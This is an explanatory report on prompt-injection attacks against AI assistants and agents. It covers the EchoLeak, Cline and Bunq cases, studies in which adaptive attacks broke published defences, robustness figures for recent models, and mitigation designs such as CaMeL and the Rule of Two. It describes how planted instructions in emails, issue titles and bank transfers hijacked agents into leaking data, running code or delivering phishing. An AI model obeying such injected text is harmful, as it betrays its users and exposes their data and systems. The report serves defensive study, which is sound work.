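Some descriptions of EchoLeak are too strong. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of attackers "weaponizing" prompt injection to steal data from a production system, although they also note in their timeline that nobody had used it outside research. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows the subject closely, described it in a blog entry as an extended variant of leaks already found in a dozen products. Ravia claims more narrowly that in earlier demonstrations either the user had to direct the chatbot to the malicious material or the attacker could extract only certain data, and this claim holds up better.

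Such leaks are possible when a system combines what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Microsoft's fix mainly addressed the last of these. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips certain links and images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's input in some situations. Those options make Copilot less useful, since employees often ask it about outside emails.

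A year later, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) announced another flaw that let an outsider extract information from Copilot. Microsoft classified this flaw as command injection too, but that classification doesn't establish whether the injected command was a prompt.

### Where the idea came from

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Early work focused on users who typed hostile instructions into a chatbot themselves to give it a different task or make it reveal its hidden instructions.

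*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) showed that an attacker could take control of a chatbot without talking to it, by putting text on a web page that the chatbot was reading for someone else. In one test, the researchers placed an instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article, which led a mock search engine built on GPT-4 to a second, longer instruction elsewhere. They also sabotaged search results and put an instruction in a picture for a model that accepts images. Two years later, EchoLeak used the same idea against a finished product that had access to private data and defences built to stop such attacks.

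### The dispute over SQL injection

Microsoft classified EchoLeak as "improper neutralization of special elements", a standard category of software weakness that also covers SQL injection. The category suits databases well because SQL has special characters, such as quotation marks, that a program can make harmless before they reach the database. English has no such characters, and any sentence in an email could work as an instruction.

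In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's case against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, a comparison the centre had once made itself. Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) notes that two years earlier the centre had suggested prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". NIST calls the two flaws similar because of their cause, while David C is worried about how to fix prompt injection, so they disagree less than the title of his post suggests.

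David C's worry comes from the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches to bring in better default settings. Companies are now adding language models to most of their applications, and he expects a similar wave of breaches if they don't design for prompt injection from the start. A developer who treats prompt injection as another form of SQL injection may wait for a standard fix that never comes.

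David C prefers a different comparison, with the "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. EchoLeak fits this description because the attacker could not open the company's files but Copilot could. Ravia similarly likens the email to a program with few privileges that uses the model's privileges. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check who is making the request, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

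Ravia is more hopeful about a technical remedy. He calls attacks like EchoLeak "LLM scope violations", meaning that untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares them to stack overflows, a kind of memory error. Once programmers had a name for stack overflows, they developed a specific defence that blocks most exploits. He wants a specific defence for scope violations too, and Aim has developed a guardrail that it says protects any AI agent.

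David C cites memory errors to argue the opposite. Engineers could deal with them because a computer can keep data and instructions separate in memory, which a language model cannot do within its input. He warns readers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection. His argument is the stronger one where a guardrail judges text by its meaning, because such a guardrail is another classifier and can fail as Microsoft's did. There would be a better case for a guardrail that tracks where each piece of text came from, although the model mixes the pieces together when it writes.

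Microsoft could fix the gaps in the link filter and browser policy that EchoLeak used to send data out, because both were ordinary software. It could not fix the model's tendency to follow instructions in an email in the same way, and how often such an email works depends heavily on the attacker's persistence. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem you "solve" and move on from.

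Like NCC Group, David C advises developers to plan for an attacker controlling the model, and to use conventional code to limit what the model's tools can do. Designs that do this systematically have existed since 2025. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right. If the remaining risk is too high, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

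### What changes when the target can act

In EchoLeak, Copilot could only read and reply. An agent that runs commands can do damage well beyond its own conversation, as Cline's developers learned in February 2026.

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with about five million installs. In December 2025, its developers set up an agent, running on Claude, to sort the bug reports and requests that people post on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post one, and the agent could run commands on the machine where it worked. In *Clinejection*, the researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026) showed that the title of a post could make the agent run an outsider's code. The agent had no permission to change Cline's source code, but it shared temporary storage with the process that published a new version every night. An attacker could use that storage to reach the publishing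 credentials.

Khan reported this on 1 January and followed up three times without getting an answer. Cline removed the agent within half an hour of Khan publishing the findings on 9 February. Cline admits in its *Post-mortem* (2026) that the team then revoked the wrong credential and left an exposed one active. On 17 February someone used it to release a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. The release stayed available for about eight hours.

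The figure in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) is based on the roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, which may not equal the number of machines. Cline rates the harm as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate project and the rest of the release was unchanged. That was luck, because whoever added OpenClaw could just as easily have added a program that steals passwords.

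SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* cautions that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker got the credential, but the evidence for prompt injection is fairly good. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to a particular post on Cline's GitHub page whose title contained an injected instruction. Khan also noticed suspicious failures in Cline's nightly releases from 31 January onwards, so somebody had probably found the weakness before it became public.

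The attacker in this case did not have to wait for an employee to ask a question, because every new post triggered the agent. The people who received unwanted software had never interacted with the agent and had only installed or updated a program. Cline concluded that letting a model with command access read strangers' text amounts to giving every GitHub user the same access. It now limits any future automation of this kind to read-only access, and it has replaced its long-lived npm publishing credentials.

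Attackers can also exploit an assistant with far less power. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a flaw they found while testing the assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent two cents to a customer's account and put instructions in the transfer description. When the customer later asked about recent transactions, the assistant could deliver a personalised phishing message inside the bank's app. The attack doesn't need a hidden channel to send data out, because the customer reads the message and may follow its instructions.

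The bunq case supports a warning from Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security organisation OWASP, that removing one part of Willison's trifecta is not a complete defence. Fogel said that attacks have worked with only two of the three parts present (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Fogel added that lists of approved commands, a common way to restrict agents, sometimes made an attack easier because they already included the commands the attacker needed.

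Agents also have ordinary bugs. In July 2026 the company Manifold Security reported that other browser extensions could start built-in tasks in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and make it read a user's email, documents and calendar. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the assistant did not check whether a click came from a person. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking. Programmers know how to add a missing check, so this flaw resembles SQL injection much more than EchoLeak did.

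### How much criminals use it

Attempts at indirect prompt injection are easy to find on the public web, but most are not very dangerous. In April 2026 Google reported searching Common Crawl for known patterns of injected text. Most matches came from articles about prompt injection, so its researchers had Gemini sort them and then checked the results by hand. The remaining matches were largely pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, and notices meant to keep AI systems away. The few attempts to steal data or delete files were crude and often looked like experiments.

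Google found 32% more malicious cases in the February 2026 archive than in the one from November 2025. It did not give the number of cases, and if that number was small, the increase may not mean much. The search also left out most social media and could not have covered private email, where an attack like EchoLeak would take place.

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reached the more alarming conclusion that attackers are "actively" using the technique. Its best example is a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this trick fooled an ad-review system in use. It grades cases by what the attacker wanted, so an attempt to delete a database counts as critical even if it could never work. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content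 Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler similarly found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

Criminals have also started selling tools that put injected instructions into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. In July 2026 Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described advertisements for them on closed forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Calendar invitations are a clever choice because some calendars add them before the recipient accepts. Other products look less impressive, such as a PDF that carried its instruction in a part of the file that an agent might never read.

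All four companies sell security products, which gives them some reason to stress the danger, yet Google and Proofpoint both describe the activity as still experimental. The Cline release is the strongest case of actual misuse among these examples, but the attacker's purpose is unknown. Successful thefts could have gone unnoticed, since a victim of something like EchoLeak would have had little reason to suspect it. Proofpoint explains the small number of attacks by saying that criminals still do so well by deceiving people that most have not needed to learn to deceive an AI system.

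## Testing prompt-injection defences against attackers who adapt

Developers measure a system's resistance to prompt injection by its attack success rate, the share of test attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Most tests replay a fixed list of attacks, often ones that people wrote against older models. Real attackers can instead use an adaptive attack, which they design with knowledge of the defence they face. The researchers behind EchoLeak did this with Copilot's safeguards. Two studies from 2025 tried both fixed and adaptive attacks on the same systems and got very different results.

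### The agent-hijacking test of January 2025

NIST calls indirect prompt injection "agent hijacking" when it makes an agent take harmful actions. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models that best resisted such attacks.

They used AgentDojo, a public benchmark from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, travel, the chat service Slack and banking) and gives the agent tools for each. In every scenario, the agent gets an ordinary task from its user and then comes across planted text containing instructions for a second, malicious task. An attack succeeds if the agent completes the second task.

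The strongest attack in the existing test worked 11% of the time. The team then wrote new attacks for this particular model, with help from the UK's AI Security Institute, and the best of them worked 81% of the time. The team developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and measured them on others, so the higher rate did not come only from fitting the attacks to the test. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that a real attacker may not need to know much about the victim's system.

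Both measurements used the same model. It resisted the older attacks much better than the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, so a company relying on the standard test would have seen real progress but badly underestimated the danger.

An average can also hide which attacks work. The team looked at five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but rates for individual tasks varied widely. The agent often downloaded and ran a malicious program, which is among the worst outcomes because it can give an attacker control of the computer.

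### Twelve defences in four families

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ten of the defences target prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model past its own restrictions.

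The team used four kinds of attacker: an algorithm that uses the model's internal calculations, a language model trained to write attacks, a search program that has a language model revise earlier attempts, and more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes. All of them tried a text, then used the defended system's response to write a better one.

Prompting defences change the text around the material the model reads. Spotlighting marks which parts of the input to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. The search program beat both more than 95% of the time. RPO adds wording optimised against known jailbreaks, and the trained attacker beat it 98% of the time.

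Some defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore them. Meta SecAlign's developers reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, but the search program succeeded 96% of the time. The trained attacker succeeded in every case against StruQ and Circuit Breakers. Nasr and colleagues saw the same failure in earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks did not protect models from new ones. Those models became more robust only when the attacks kept improving during training.

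Filtering defences use a separate classifier to detect malicious text. Many of the successful attacks did not look harmful, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many ordinary messages.

Secret-knowledge defences rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspect text, and raises an alarm if the word is missing from the output. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent takes the same action, the instruction probably came from the outside text. The trained attacker got past Data Sentinel in every case. MELON did slightly better at first, but the search program's success rate against it on one model rose from 76% to 95% once the program had a full description of the defence.

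The search program attacked seven of the defences, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with up to 800 tries at each scenario. The last column of the table shows how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks the agent could still complete.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (prompting) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
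| Prompt Sandwiching (prompting) | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON (secret knowledge) | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard did best, but it cut the number of tasks the agent could finish by almost half. Some of its apparent strength may come from the agent completing fewer tasks of any kind, including the attacker's.

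Combining defences did not reliably help. Adding Spotlighting to Meta SecAlign cut the fixed attack's success rate from 5% to 1%, but the search program still succeeded 99% of the time.

These attackers had advantages that a stranger sending an email would lack. The search program had access to each filter's confidence that a text was malicious, and the team set no tight limit on computing power. Nasr and colleagues defend this as normal practice in security research, where a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works. That is a fair standard for calling a defence robust, but the 90% figures do not predict how often real attacks will succeed. The search program needed few tries, however. Where it succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of tries was between 13 and 46, depending on the defence.

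The human competitors had less information. They could watch the agent work, but nobody told them whether it had a defence. They still beat every challenge. People and the search program both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the program succeeded in 69% of them.

Most individual submissions failed, however. Only two or three in a thousand worked against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching. Success rates were higher with some defences than without them. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A filter is unlikely to make attacks easier, so the difference probably reflects who attempted each challenge and how hard they tried.

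The team did not test designs such as CaMeL, which plan the agent's actions before it reads any outside text, because most of the chosen attacks could not have worked against them.

### Why a fixed list overstates safety

GPT-5 Mini is the clearest example of this problem. AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against the undefended model, while the search program succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A useless defence added to this model would therefore have scored perfectly against the fixed attack.

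Published attacks also lose their value as a test once developers know about them. A developer can train a model on them, deliberately or not, and the model may learn to recognise those particular texts without becoming any harder to fool with new ones. This matters less in most of machine learning, where doing well on familiar cases is still useful, than in security, where attackers will look for unfamiliar ones.

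An adaptive test can prove that a defence is broken, but a defence that passes may still be weak, because the tester may have given up too soon. Data Sentinel's designers tried adaptive attacks and reported that it missed almost none of them, but Nasr and colleagues tried harder and got past it. They therefore advise anyone who proposes a defence to spend time trying to break it by hand, and to make it easy for others to do the same.

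### What repeated attempts add

Anthropic has reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded 1% of the time. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes this rate as a meaningful risk, not a solved problem. Whether 1% is low depends on how many times an attacker can try.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The attacker has an even chance of at least one success after 69 attempts. If the developer cuts p to 0.1%, the probability over 100 attempts drops to 9.5%.

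In practice, attempts are seldom independent. When NIST's team repeated each of its five malicious tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. Some attacks evidently had a much lower chance of success than others, and repeating them helped less.

A later model showed the same pattern. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, worked 17.8% of the time on the first try when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. After 200 tries, the success rate had risen to 78.6%. If each try had succeeded independently at the first-try rate, the figure would have passed 99% within 25 tries.

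The same 1% attack success rate can therefore mean different levels of risk. If an attack always succeeds in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the others, repeating it in one of those 99 gains the attacker nothing. If the attacker learns from each failure, later attempts are more likely to succeed and the formula underestimates the risk. A defender who notices the early failures and blocks the sender reduces the risk.

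If an attacker sends the same text to a hundred employees who use the same assistant, the copies will tend to succeed or fail together. The chance of any breach may stay close to 1%, but a breach could affect most of the hundred mailboxes.

### How robust the newest models are

Recent models resist prompt injection much better than those in the 2025 studies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's automated attacker succeeded in 0.21% of indirect attacks, down from 3.77% for the previous model. OpenAI has dropped two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models score too well for the results to be informative.

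OpenAI and Anthropic also report results on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan that covers coding, tool use and computer use. The Decoder gives Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, including a test in which no attack on a browser agent succeeded.

| Model | Setting | Conditions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
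| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 attempts, safeguards on | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | Average per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 attempts per scenario, safeguards on | 8.5% |

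Most of these numbers cannot be compared. Claude Opus 4.6 looks either invulnerable or highly vulnerable depending on the setting. GPT-6 Astra's 0.21% is a rate per attempt, which would give an attacker a 19% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, while its 8.5% covers 15 attempts. Even the two Gray Swan scores may not justify ranking Claude Opus 5 above GPT-6 Astra, because Gray Swan takes its attacks from a series of contests and the set can change between model launches.

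Comparisons between models from the same developer are more reliable. On the Gray Swan benchmark, where lower scores are better, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% and GPT-6 Astra scored 8.5%, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.5% and Claude Opus 5 scored 2.0%. Both drops look like real improvements.

The scores may still overstate how well the models resist attacks. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker and uses the same approach to test them. Claude Opus 5's perfect browser score comes from 129 scenarios, and a model with a true failure rate of 2% would pass all of them about 7% of the time.

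The Gray Swan benchmark that OpenAI used is also a fixed list of 1,810 attacks from contests held by April 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so nobody developed those attacks against the released model. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Replaying old attacks on a stronger new model may therefore reveal little about what a determined person could do to it.

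In that competition, hosted by Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. Attempts succeeded far more often against some models than others, and the more capable models were not consistently safer.

Newer models are also vulnerable. The security company PromptArmor reports in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks have worked on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from reporting them, but one success is enough to show that a model is not immune.

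Indirect attacks, the kind an email assistant mostly faces, also remain harder to stop than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came straight from the user, but failed more often when it came through tools or outside content.

### What developers say in reply

Developers mostly accept that they cannot rule out prompt injection. In comments reported by ITPro, OpenAI compares it to scams, which are also "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'". The company argues that it can still reduce the harm by finding new attacks automatically, training its models on them and adding safeguards around the model. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft combines Spotlighting with hardened system prompts and a filter. Attacks in the 2025 study broke Spotlighting and several filters, but Microsoft does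 not rely on any single defence.

The argument is a good one when attackers are careless. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attempts, and most of the injected text that Google found on the public web was crude. Lower success rates also help with monitoring, because an attacker who needs 200 tries gives the defender many more chances to notice the attack than one who needs five.

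Monitoring for repeated attack attempts is weaker against someone who can practise out of the victim's sight. Anyone can buy a subscription to a popular assistant, try out attacks on their own account and send the victim only the one that works. The provider might spot the practice runs, but the victim's company would not. If the product uses an open model, the attacker can practise on a private computer, where the provider can't see the attempts either.

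Some outside researchers told Fortune (2025) that much of security is a cat-and-mouse game, but that it was unclear whether the benefits of AI agents justified giving them broad access. The article quotes George Chalhoub of University College London, who warns that an injected agent could extract a user's emails or get at their passwords. The objection does not depend on the exact success rate, because a single successful attack on an agent that holds a user's passwords can do most of the damage, and none of the developers' figures rules one out.

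## CaMeL and other designs that limit what injected text can do

The prompting, training and filtering defences that Nasr and colleagues broke are all meant to stop a model from obeying injected text. Other designs use ordinary software to limit the damage when a model obeys it anyway. The best known is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

### One model plans and another reads

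CaMeL (2025) builds on Willison's proposal in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) to split an assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never reads outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model outputs a command to fetch it, and the controller runs the command and stores the email under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model then outputs a command to summarize VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2 and shows it to the user. The privileged model handles only the two names, so an instruction in the email never reaches the model that could act on it.

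Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it would make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. It also had a weakness he had not noticed. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, that model may return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model will send the document there without seeing the address.

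### How CaMeL handles the meeting notes

CaMeL closes this gap by keeping track of where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the method. For Bob's document, it works roughly like this:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
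2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and tags them with their source and the people who may read them. CaMeL's designers call these tags capabilities.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns a name and an address in the format that the program asked for. The interpreter tags both as coming from the notes.
4. The interpreter fetches the document, which has tags of its own.
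5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter runs a policy, a piece of code that examines the action, its inputs and their tags, and then allows or refuses it. A policy might allow the email only if the recipient is a trusted address. Otherwise the assistant can ask the user to approve it.

Planted text in the notes can still change some parts of this task.

| Part of the task | What planted text can do | What limits the harm |
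|---|---|---|
| Choice and order of steps | Nothing | The privileged model wrote the program before any model read the notes |
| Bob's address | Replace it with another address | The policy refuses an untrusted recipient or asks the user |
| The document's name | Replace it with the name of another file | A policy can refuse to send a file that the recipient may not read |
| A summary of the notes, if the user wants one | Make it false or misleading | Nothing in CaMeL |

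If the attacker substitutes a different file that Bob is also allowed to read, the policy won't block it and Bob will get the wrong document.

The split also benefits privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's computer. The company that hosts the larger planning model would then see the user's request but not the notes.

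### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the main guarantee, control-flow integrity. An agent has it if all its actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The plan can include alternatives, such as searching the archive if a file is missing, and outside text may influence which one the agent follows but cannot add a new one. An attacker cannot get around this with more attempts or better wording, as they could with a filter. The policies add a second guarantee, that no action will break the rules set for it.

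Neither guarantee means that what the assistant tells its user is true. The message that Vissers and Van hamme planted in a bank transfer could probably still reach the customer through CaMeL, because the plan includes showing the customer a description of recent transactions.

CaMeL also cannot help much when the user asks the assistant to follow instructions in a document, such as a file with a bill to pay. If an attacker has replaced the file, the user has in effect asked the assistant to make the attacker's payment. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that an attack of this kind was one of only two counted as successful in CaMeL's original evaluation, and that CaMeL's designers consider such cases outside its scope. The other was a scoring error, in which the assistant quoted hotel reviews and the benchmark mistook the quotation for a successful attack.

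*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the user's own request must also be trustworthy. If a user pastes text from a malicious web page into the request, the planning model reads that text directly.

The second guarantee depends on how good the policies are. If a policy trusts every address within the company, an attacker could still get the assistant to send a colleague a misleading message. Somebody has to write these rules and keep them up to date, which makes Willison "deeply nervous" after two decades in application security. Strict rules lead to frequent approval requests, and people who see too many requests start approving everything. Willison mentions that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email in 2025, while jet-lagged.

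The interpreter can also have flaws, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL tracks information. One gap, of a kind known since the 1970s, is that a program can reveal a secret by skipping a step as well as by taking one, but CaMeL updates tags only for the steps that run. Another is that CaMeL retries failed programs using code outside the part that tracks data, so the pattern of failures can leak information. CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is sound, and its designers have called formalising it a "crucial direction" for future work.

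### What the protection costs

The survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo in its original evaluation, with comparable task performance. Other researchers later confirmed the security in their own tests but found a much larger loss of usefulness, most of it caused by the policies.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested CaMeL, with and without its policies, and a rival system called ELBA on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. The table shows how many tasks each completed with no attack.

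| Model | CaMeL, no policies | CaMeL, policies on | ELBA, no policies | ELBA, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Policies stopped CaMeL from completing about two thirds of the tasks and ELBA from completing about two fifths. Garby and colleagues found a similar drop on the banking tasks. CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs with policies on, about half as many as without them. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks across AgentDojo's four settings but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

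Many of these failures result from the tasks themselves. If a user wants to pay a bill stored in a file, the amount and account number come from an untrusted source, and a strict policy blocks their use. In practice the user could approve the payment, so the tests probably overstate the loss. But each approval adds to the fatigue that worries Willison.

Planning without seeing any data also makes tasks harder to complete. The planning model must write code to handle results it hasn't seen, so developers have to describe in advance the format of everything each tool returns. Even then, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without policies lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, though by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This loss may keep shrinking as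 models get better at planning, but the loss caused by policies is less likely to shrink, because a strict policy blocks the same payment however capable the model is.

CaMeL also needs more computation. With GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task, the highest overhead of any defence it compared.

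A developer could keep most of the usefulness by leaving the policies off, and test results make this tempting. When Peters-Gill and colleagues did so in a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents, CaMeL still cut the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the drop came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded only 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5.

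Garby and colleagues' analysis helps explain why CaMeL does so well without policies. They looked at 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed an action that would never appear in a sensible plan for the user's task, so planning first was enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan already included the action the attacker wanted, such as a payment, so the attacker only had to change a value. With policies off, attacks on one of the models succeeded in three of 141 runs of these 47 combinations.

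Three successful attacks is a small number, but AgentDojo uses a fixed list of attacks, and the adaptive tests showed that such a list is a poor guide to how well a defense works. Without policies, the only protection against a false account number ending up in a payment is the quarantined model's own resistance to injected text. Two attacks also succeeded because the planning model wrote a program that would carry out any instructions it found in a file, which defeats the purpose of planning first.

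### Simpler restrictions

A company can apply the same principle without an interpreter. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable safety guarantees with today's language models, so they ask which useful agents people can build safely now. Their rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They describe six patterns that enforce this rule, each limiting the agent's flexibility to a different degree.

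| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Which listed action runs, if the attacker controls the request |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside text | The content of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
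| Dual LLM | Willison's privileged and quarantined models | The values that the quarantined model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | The values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its final answer | Whatever text remains in the input |

The action selector is the safest design and the least flexible. It suits a customer-service chatbot that only needs to find an order or open a settings page, but developers have to anticipate every request. Map-reduce works well for searching a folder of invoices. Injected text in a malicious file can make the assistant count that file as an invoice, but cannot make it email other files to the attacker.

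An email assistant is harder to protect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that fixing its plan in advance would make it only slightly less useful, because the content of incoming mail should rarely decide which steps it takes. But users will also ask it to answer an email with whatever information the sender wants. The sender's text then legitimately influences what the assistant looks up and writes, and an injected instruction could make it hide private information in the reply in a form that even a careful user would miss. CaMeL tags each value with who may read it, so it could catch this if the tags were accurate.

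Meta's Agents Rule of Two is simpler still. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta's hypothetical Email-Bot could meet the rule by reading mail only from trusted senders, by working in a test environment with no private data, or by sending mail to strangers only after a person has checked the draft. An agent's permissions can also change partway through a session. It might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

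The rule is close to Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property also covers damage that doesn't require sending data out, such as deleting files. A developer can easily apply the rule by checking a list of the agent's tools, but may miss a property if the list is incomplete. Cline's agent might have seemed to have only two of the properties because it could not change the source code, but the storage it shared with the publishing process gave it the third.

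Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's answers or stop people from approving a warning without reading it. The rule is also much less precise than CaMeL because it applies to a whole session. An assistant that has read one stranger's email needs supervision for everything it sends afterwards, while CaMeL could let it send a trusted colleague a message that contains nothing from that email.

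### Successors to CaMeL

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent, but developers increasingly have a coordinating agent hand out work to several others. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that such a system can be insecure even if every agent in it runs CaMeL. In their demonstration, one agent looked up job applicants in a database, the coordinator summarised the information, and another agent sent the summary to a colleague. The lookup agent and the coordinator both treated text planted in the database as data. But the coordinator then included the summary in its message to the sending agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider as well as to the colleague.

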